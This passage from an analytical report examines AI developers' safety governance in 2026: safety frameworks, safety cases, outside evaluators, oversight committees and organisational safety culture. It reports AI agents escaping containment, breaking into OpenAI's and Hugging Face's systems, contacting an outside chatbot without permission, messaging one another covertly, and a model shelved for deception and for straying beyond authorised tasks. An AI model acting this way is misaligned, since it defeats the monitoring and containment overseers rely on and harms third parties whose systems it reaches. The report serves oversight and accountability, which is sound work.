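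The wording also left companies free to change their minds. Many wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like an executive in charge of risk. Some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the documents may be more useful for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold companies to account.

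The study acknowledges limits to its scores. They measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. They record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. A careful company could score badly because its document is short, while a careless one could raise its score by improving only its document, which would be another case of paper safety. The criteria also come from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the assessment, so companies that prefer another approach to risk start at a disadvantage. The study also predates the 2026 versions. Anthropic has since dropped its old commitment to pause, which would probably lower its score, and added the Risk Reports, which would probably raise it.

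### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

To find out whether any of this restrains a company, it helps to look at decisions that cost it something. OpenAI made three in the second half of 2026:

| When | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August | Paused work on its next model and put its largest planned training run on hold | A security incident, and tests suggesting that the model might be dangerously good at hacking |
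| 20 September to 1 October | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | An agent in training gained limited access to the internet |
| Late September | Shelved a model planned for October | Poor results in alignment tests |

The security incident took place in July, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking ability. The models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI said in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to test their abilities fully, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*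 (2026).

The frameworks were poorly suited to this event. An internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of it, so a rule about when to deploy a model would not have covered it. The damage was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion. The incident also fell between two categories, because OpenAI's rules on hacking mainly concern people who use a model to attack others, and its tiers for loss of control were still exploratory. A safety engineer who started from the hazard "a model under test can reach other people's computers" would not have needed to classify the incident.

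OpenAI responded by pausing some work in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra, its next major model, until the work met stricter security controls (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). On 18 August it said its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, remained on hold. It also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest model intended for release.

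The Preparedness Framework did play a part here. Internal tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, at which the framework requires safeguards during development, so OpenAI had a published reason to stop long before release. Lehane later cited the framework when he wrote that the company would slow or stop development that posed an unacceptable risk.

But a threshold only requires a company's safeguards to be sufficient, and the incident showed that OpenAI's were not. Without it, OpenAI might have noticed the same threshold approaching and judged its existing isolation good enough. The incident also exposed gaps in the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version while the largest run was on hold. Because OpenAI was rewriting its rules during the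 emergency they were meant for, it is hard to describe the company as simply following them. It was learning from an accident, as other industries have done.

### A second escape

OpenAI's new monitoring had its first serious test on 20 September, when an agent training on search tasks got a message to an outside chatbot, though it was not supposed to have internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of barriers.

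About a month after OpenAI announced that it was strengthening containment, containment failed again. Detection worked much better than in July, when OpenAI began to treat the problem as a security incident only the day after an internal service became unstable and went down.

Safety cases seem to have played no role in the September pause. OpenAI did not publish its guidelines on writing them for training runs until 28 September, when the pause was already under way. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) reported that the company announced the pause and the guidelines on the same day.

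### The guidelines of 28 September

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* opens with the belief that a developer should have to set out its safety reasoning in a structured document before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the document would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make a safety case for an AI model as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

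卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure:

1. The case covers how the team trains the model to behave well, how it isolates the model and how it monitors it. For the first part, the team checks its training data, repairs tasks on which the model can cheat, and tracks whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. For the second, it protects the isolation in several layers, attacks it continually to find weaknesses, and keeps records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter.
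2. Somebody outside the training team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, each high-priority alert has a deadline. If nobody acknowledges the alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
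5. If someone discovers a problem that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan for pausing every run that depends on it.
6. After a serious incident, researchers look for its causes in the training by changing or rerunning parts of it. Staff get regular updates and can ask to see the original records. OpenAI publishes the findings once the investigation is over, and tells affected outsiders as soon as possible.

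The leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is true. Yang adds that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, so it can undo the effects of the model's output.

On paper, this is a much larger concession to safety engineering than anything in the three companies' frameworks. A veto would give at least one person whose job is safety the authority that the team in Mylius's scenario lacked. These guidelines also specify who holds the veto, a detail that Stelling and colleagues had complained was missing from frameworks. The dissent report resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed. OpenAI would write the argument before training continues, so the argument could influence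 how the model turns out, as the York researchers wanted.

One weakness is that the research leaders responsible for a run also help review its safety case, so at least one reviewer may have a strong interest in going ahead. This matters less than it would under a majority vote, since a single veto can stop the run. A second weakness is that the case begins with a list of safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby would begin with the hazards and ask which safeguards each one needs, and the July incident shows what a company can miss by starting with the safeguards instead.

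The automatic pause would not have helped on 20 September. It applies when nobody acknowledges an alert, and on that day somebody was looking at the alert within three minutes. Almost all of the delay came afterwards, and the rule does not require people to act on an alert once they have acknowledged it.

OpenAI wrote most of the guidelines as recommendations. It said it was still putting them into practice and expected to change them in the coming weeks.

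### What was in force by November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November, describes the controls it had in place by then. OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases, and that a safety review of both the model and its safeguards has to take place before a model moves from one stage of use to the next. The protections change with each stage:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
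|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for their real work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation after the fact |

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at the research stage, which is close to the critics' position. OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break the isolation. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and automatically stops the job. This corrects the fault that the alert deadline would have left in place, because nobody has to decide to stop the job first.

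OpenAI's Control Room, a central system, can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It operates below the level of researchers' own programs, so it works even if they forgot to build in a stop function. If the Control Room breaks down, the output of frontier models stops too. This is roughly what a commenter had proposed in one of the discussions of Byrnes's essay: a simple switch with nothing for an AI to interpret. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order, and in September two and a half hours passed between the first human check and the stop.

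The risk grows when staff begin to use a model in their ordinary work, because it can then access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and it monitors every use. After public release, the company relies even more on alignment and filters. A critic might object that the model's own good behaviour then matters most where the most people can come to harm. But OpenAI cannot isolate a model from customers. The alternative would be to sell a less capable model, or to sell it for fewer purposes, which is what Dobbe recommends.

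OpenAI attributes these technical controls to two escapes. They are specific enough for an auditor to test, for example by giving a stop order and timing the response, or by checking whether frontier training has a connection to the internet. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a safety case has ever led to a veto. Until OpenAI reports one, the technical controls are better evidence that its practice has changed.

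### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a safety standard leading to a costly decision. At the end of September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of Astra, a successor to the model it had paused in August. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said Astra fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that Astra was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

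OpenAI's decision met the test that Kroll and colleagues had set for leadership, because the model failed and the company did not ship it. No accident forced the decision, but OpenAI made it in the same month as the second escape, when its leaders had good reason to be cautious. A few weeks earlier, Lehane had written that Astra had to pass a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company, so OpenAI was already treating such tests as a requirement.

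This result is awkward for the critics because OpenAI let a launch depend on the kind of test they distrust. The decision was sensible even by Leveson's standards, since a deceptive model is a worse component in almost any system. But a model that had learned to hide its deception might have passed the test, and OpenAI could then have released it with too much confidence.

The decision also hurt OpenAI less than it might have. The company released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only weeks longer for an upgrade. Greenblatt's doubts were about pauses that could last for years while competitors carried on, and no company faced so severe a test in 2026.

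### Fourteen days

On 30 November, Anthropic committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes this promise from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wanted to prevent the tightest version of a loop in which each new model immediately starts to improve the next, and to give human researchers time to study each model first.

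Amodei acknowledged that two weeks is much less than the 60 days or more he discussed in the same essay. However, the promise does not depend on what competitors do, unlike the industry recommendations in Anthropic's policy. An auditor with access to Anthropic's logs could check it by comparing two dates, without having to judge whether an argument is strong enough. Leveson sees the same advantage in detailed rules.

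On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how smart AI becomes relative to people, and said the limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. Such limits would put the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. Someone would also have to measure the difference in intelligence and decide how much confidence is enough.

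## Have AI developers accepted that their own organisation is part of the safety problem?

AI developers now largely accept that how they run their companies can cause accidents. In September 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside researchers work inside the company and examine what it does. Outsiders have learned more as a result, but gained very little power to stop anything. OpenAI fired three of its own safety researchers between making its promise and acting on it.

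### How organisations cause accidents

Nuclear safety experts introduced the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It means the shared habits and incentives that shape how an organisation treats risk when nobody is checking. When the term appeared, researchers were already arguing about whether good habits are enough.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow described two properties that make a system dangerous. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the parts affect one another in ways nobody expects. The second is tight coupling, which means that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff, and that extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding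 complexity. AI agents tighten the coupling considerably. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has criticised OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the agents that broke into Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions in one weekend.

Other researchers asked why some organisations do dangerous, complicated work with so few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and first studied a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and an aircraft carrier. People in these organisations treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong rather than as proof that the safeguards work. In a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem decides what to do, whatever their rank.

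In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, Leveson and two colleagues disagreed with both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. They thought Perrow gave up too early, because designers can often simplify a system or loosen its coupling. In air traffic control, for example, designers keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to recover from a mistake. The controllers' good habits are only part of the reason the system is safe.

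Even a careful organisation can gradually lower its safety standards. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any such damage. The shuttle returned safely each time, and engineers and managers came to treat more damage as acceptable. In January 1986 they launched Challenger on an unusually cold morning, and the seals failed. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules.

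Managers can only notice this drift if their staff report problems, and staff who expect punishment will keep quiet. Safety researchers therefore recommend a just culture, in which managers define acceptable conduct in advance and do not punish anyone for failures that result from it, though they can still punish recklessness.

### Alignment writers on organisations

Some alignment writers took up these questions early. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which MIRI published only in 2022. He wanted a project to have trustworthy leaders, enough resources, strong security, the ability to keep dangerous research private, a commitment to the common good, and staff who habitually think about how an AI could go wrong. Almost all of these are requirements for the organisation rather than the model. But his ideal project keeps secrets and depends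 on the character of its leaders, while the system safety critics want records, protected channels for reporting concerns, and outside audits. A company that tries to do both has to decide which secrets its auditors may see.

In 2022, Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, spent about ten hours researching high-reliability organisations. In *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, he was most struck by hospitals, which had tried to copy aircraft carriers. One report credited a set of organisational changes with reducing serious safety events to zero over nine years. Arnold found this hard to believe, partly because the report vaguely defined such an event as a departure from the standard of care. Still, he was encouraged that an industry might have deliberately become safer.

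Arnold was less sure that the lessons apply to AI research. Hospitals and aircraft carriers attempt roughly the same thing every day, and a mistake usually causes an accident soon afterwards. A research company does something new each time and may not discover a mistake for years. He thought that engineers who design new aircraft might be a better model than the crews who fly them, though he didn't know where to read about those engineers. He expected AI companies to benefit from tracking failures and auditing their own practices. He had doubts about letting the most knowledgeable person decide, because the best designer of AI systems may have no instinct for what could go wrong.

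In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside listed organisational risk as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competition between developers and AI systems that escape control. They recommended internal auditors, a chief risk officer and a rule that developers must show a system is safe before they deploy it. These proposals went well beyond Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper, which praised safety culture but proposed no research on it.

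In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model on human preferences when a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write the most offensive text it could. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished. Their paper suggested a version of the cord that lets any worker at a Toyota factory stop the production line. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were among the eight people who wrote it. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2026. At least some alignment researchers therefore had the idea of borrowing an emergency stop from another industry seven years before OpenAI described its Control Room.

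### Do checklists travel?

A sceptic can reply that the methods of safe industries suit well-understood work. A pilot's checklist helps because people know what has to happen before take-off. Nobody understands a new AI model that well, so a checklist can only cover dangers somebody has already thought of. It may become a ritual that reassures managers without protecting anyone. The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents", and his examples included official plans for cleaning up huge oil spills.

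Experience in surgery supports the sceptic's point about rituals more than the one about well-understood work. A 2009 study found that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a short surgical checklist. Ontario then pressed all of its hospitals to adopt one. They reported almost universal use, but a 2014 study of 101 of them found no significant fall in deaths. Surgeons in Ontario understood their work well, so the difference was probably in how seriously the operating teams took the list, which is a matter of culture.

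Much of what the critics ask for also requires little understanding of AI. A company can decide who may halt a training run, and make sure that a warning reaches that person, without a theory of neural networks.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to act before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain put together a timeline, largely from details that OpenAI had released:

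- In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but did not grasp what this meant.
- On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability. They advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the hacking tests three days later.

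One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI has also acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running during these tests.

This seems to closely resemble Vaughan's account of Challenger. People saw the agents do things that the design did not allow, nothing terrible followed, and work continued. In STAMP's terms, the people who received the feedback had the wrong process model, since they took the agents' behaviour for a nuisance. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the board's safety committee. The pattern is clearer in hindsight, and people in any large research organisation see many odd events that lead nowhere. But high-reliability organisations investigate odd events because it is hard to tell at the time which ones matter.

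OpenAI was also changing how it managed safety that month. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the head of safety's role. Such an executive can settle disputes quickly and is accountable for the outcome. But the same person then has to push for fast research while supporting the people who slow it down, and a safety team that loses an argument has no separate way to reach the company's top leadership.

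### Robinson's nuclear plants

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the company's safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

David Robinson gave a fuller account when he resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led transparency work on the safety team and, by his own account, the writing of the safety reports for major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, which it calls iterative deployment. The company releases something, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is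 Broken'* (2026).

Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Few people from inside a frontier developer have come closer to the critics' position. Robinson blamed the company's pace and described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, which is how a safety engineer would describe most people involved in accidents.

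The comparison is limited because the crew of a nuclear plant runs the same reactor for decades, whereas an AI company trains a different model every few months. Perrow also developed his theory by studying a nuclear accident, and he would have warned Robinson that layers of backup can hide faults from the operators. Slow planning is the more useful half of the advice. Trial and error is a good way to learn as long as the errors stay small, but Robinson claims they no longer do, and the July incident supports him.

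OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The reply covered safeguards but not the sprint "from one launch to the next" that Robinson complained about.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the last week of September, just as it published its guidelines on safety cases. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni, who had written about safety cases at Apollo Research, was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring.

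OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company gave no further details. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cited a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

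The researchers replied in a letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at the company. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they describe each case:

- Korbak was dealing with outside investigators while OpenAI was still writing the rules for an investigation without precedent. He made every effort to follow the policies as they stood.
- Balesni discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.
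- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also deny leaking information to a news site about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say OpenAI never raised with them a rumoured accusation about a shared board memo.

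The two sides seem to agree that Korbak and Balesni shared information with outsiders as part of their work. They disagree about whether the rules forbade what was shared, and about the motive for the dismissals. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company treated conduct that had been normal a month earlier as grounds for dismissal. In a separate post, reported by Chan, Balesni wrote that the three lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing the policies and the messages.

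The dismissals don't by themselves show that OpenAI has a bad safety culture. A company that holds dangerous models needs secrets, and a just culture allows it to fire somebody who knowingly gives them away. But employees must be able to tell beforehand what they are forbidden to disclose. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out in writing how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would be sensible whichever side is right. They also say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal, because the remaining staff know only that three colleagues who worked on safety were gone within a week.

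Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, wrote on X that California protects employees who report to the government or within their own company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Nolan quotes him as saying that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Bullock took no position on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, took the case as evidence that self-policing is dangerous.

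### Assessors in the building

Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. It adds that the danger often lies as much in the company's behaviour as in the model, for example in whether the company monitors every use of a model and how it reacts to worrying behaviour. This is the critics' central claim, now made by an organisation that became known for testing models for scheming. Apollo supports the point with a report by METR, so the two fields seem to have come to agree on this.

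Evaluators also worked on the developer's terms. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. After the July incident, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days inside the company to investigate.

Anthropic then said it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices as well as assess its models. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. In November it announced agreements with four organisations, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI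 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what the company's own tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
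| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The agreements improve on what evaluators had before. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. Evaluators can also see some of the same source code, training data and monitoring records as OpenAI's researchers.

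Employees have much wider access, however. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. Apollo can publish what it learns from such discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

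Some of these limits are reasonable. A confirmation rule keeps rumours out of a public report, and readers would learn something from a refusal. But the restrictions most limit evidence about the organisation. A model's training records will not show that a manager ignored a warning because a launch was near. The remark on 27 June that stopping the test was unnecessary is the kind of thing people write in chat messages. Apart from Apollo's look at internal use, the four assessments mostly concern models, tests and monitors, and none examines how OpenAI makes decisions. A safety engineer would want at least one assessor to study that.

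OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to back away from. Mowshowitz agreed that the terms fall short of the promise, but was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to. He thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work.

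### A committee that can delay a launch

OpenAI also has an overseer with real power, its nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards and halt the release of a model. When the company restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that directors consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. Because the committee has made the company wait, its work matters more than most of the documents that developers have published.

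The committee's independence and access to information are weaker. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members all work part-time, has its own staff to oversee the company. Two new directors of both the nonprofit and the company also run businesses that are major OpenAI customers.

Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September. He helped write the 2016 agenda on concrete problems in AI safety. His appointment met a condition of the restructuring about six weeks before the deadline. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, he and Kolter are the only two of the 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board. STAMP's diagram places the nonprofit above the company, but by that count nine people sit on both boards. Christiano brings expertise that the board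 needs, but he cannot make up for a lack of staff on his own.

Outsiders also can't tell which standard the committee applies. After OpenAI's August pause, a contributor to the Alignment Forum pointed out that the company would resume once it had specified safeguards that met "a Critical standard", but had not said what that standard was. According to *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, people could therefore follow the process perfectly without the public learning anything. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, but as of September it had not updated the Preparedness Framework with the safeguards such a model needs.

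### Anthropic and Google

OpenAI has had the most public trouble, but its rivals have had similar problems. Not For Private Gain reports that models made by Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' computers after somebody accidentally left them in an environment without proper isolation. It describes OpenAI's incident as arguably the most serious.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years working on the first stage of model training there and at OpenAI, and his posts drew more than 100 million views. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits him with getting three senators from opposite sides of the debate to back the same bill. AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his warning that people should not underestimate the technology's power. That warning is about AI in general, and it reveals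 less about how a company manages risk than Robinson's essay does.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic has worked to build a relatively strong safety culture, but that it is still inadequate. The company, now worth about $1 trillion, has sold shares to the public. This creates a new source of pressure, because shareholders are also controllers and most of them want growth. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

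In November, Anthropic let an outside group, METR, publish uncomfortable findings about how much the company uses AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR writes that the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds its successors, and some people responded by calling for new laws. Anthropic's own Risk Reports cover some of the same topics, but METR was able to draw its own conclusions.

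The best evidence about Google concerns technical access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial of outside auditing on one of Google's smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google and the auditor approved the tests and agreed who would receive the results before the tests ran in a sealed computing environment. The trial showed that this method adds little computing overhead, less than 5%. But the auditor could not inspect all of the code, and Google's own services issued and checked the certificate meant to verify the environment. The auditor therefore still had to trust Google, a limitation it knew about and accepted for the trial.

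### Information and power

The arrangements now in place or under discussion differ in the two things a STAMP controller needs, feedback and authority:

| Arrangement | What the controller can learn | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in OpenAI managers' performance reviews | Whatever the company records about itself | Reward or punish managers, from inside the company |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Publish findings |
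| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | What the company reports and what members ask for | Delay or halt a release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports and outside reviews | Appoint some directors |
| European Union's AI Office | Companies' frameworks, documents and its own tests | Fine a developer or restrict a model |
| California's attorney general | Documents under subpoena | Take a company to court |

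Using performance reviews to encourage safety still leaves the developer controlling itself, but it addresses a real problem, since managers will neglect safety if their careers depend only on launches. However, OpenAI's September guidelines would hold leaders accountable for incidents, which could give them a reason to conceal what went wrong. A just culture would instead judge managers by how quickly problems came to light.

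The EU's code of practice asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture, and mentions leaders who set an example, staff who can challenge decisions and anonymous surveys on whether people feel able to raise concerns. Retaliating against workers who take concerns about severe risks to the authorities also counts against a company under the code. Like California's law, the code would not clearly protect someone who went to a private evaluator. A survey can become a formality as easily as a checklist can, but an official who reads the same survey every year might notice if the answers suddenly got worse.

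The authorities can compel a company to act, but they mostly learn about problems afterwards. California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena around 1 October, more than two months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident. According to Nolan, federal regulators had by then begun investigating safety practices at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The assessors may see a danger while there is still time to act, but they can only write about it.

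In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block a dangerous training run. If the evaluators reported to the officials who held that power, an outside controller would for the first time have both current information and the means to act on it. The officials would also need enough expertise to understand the reports, and Leveson, in her argument against safety cases, doubted that regulators would have it. The evaluators would also need to hear from employees, who may be reluctant to talk to them after September.
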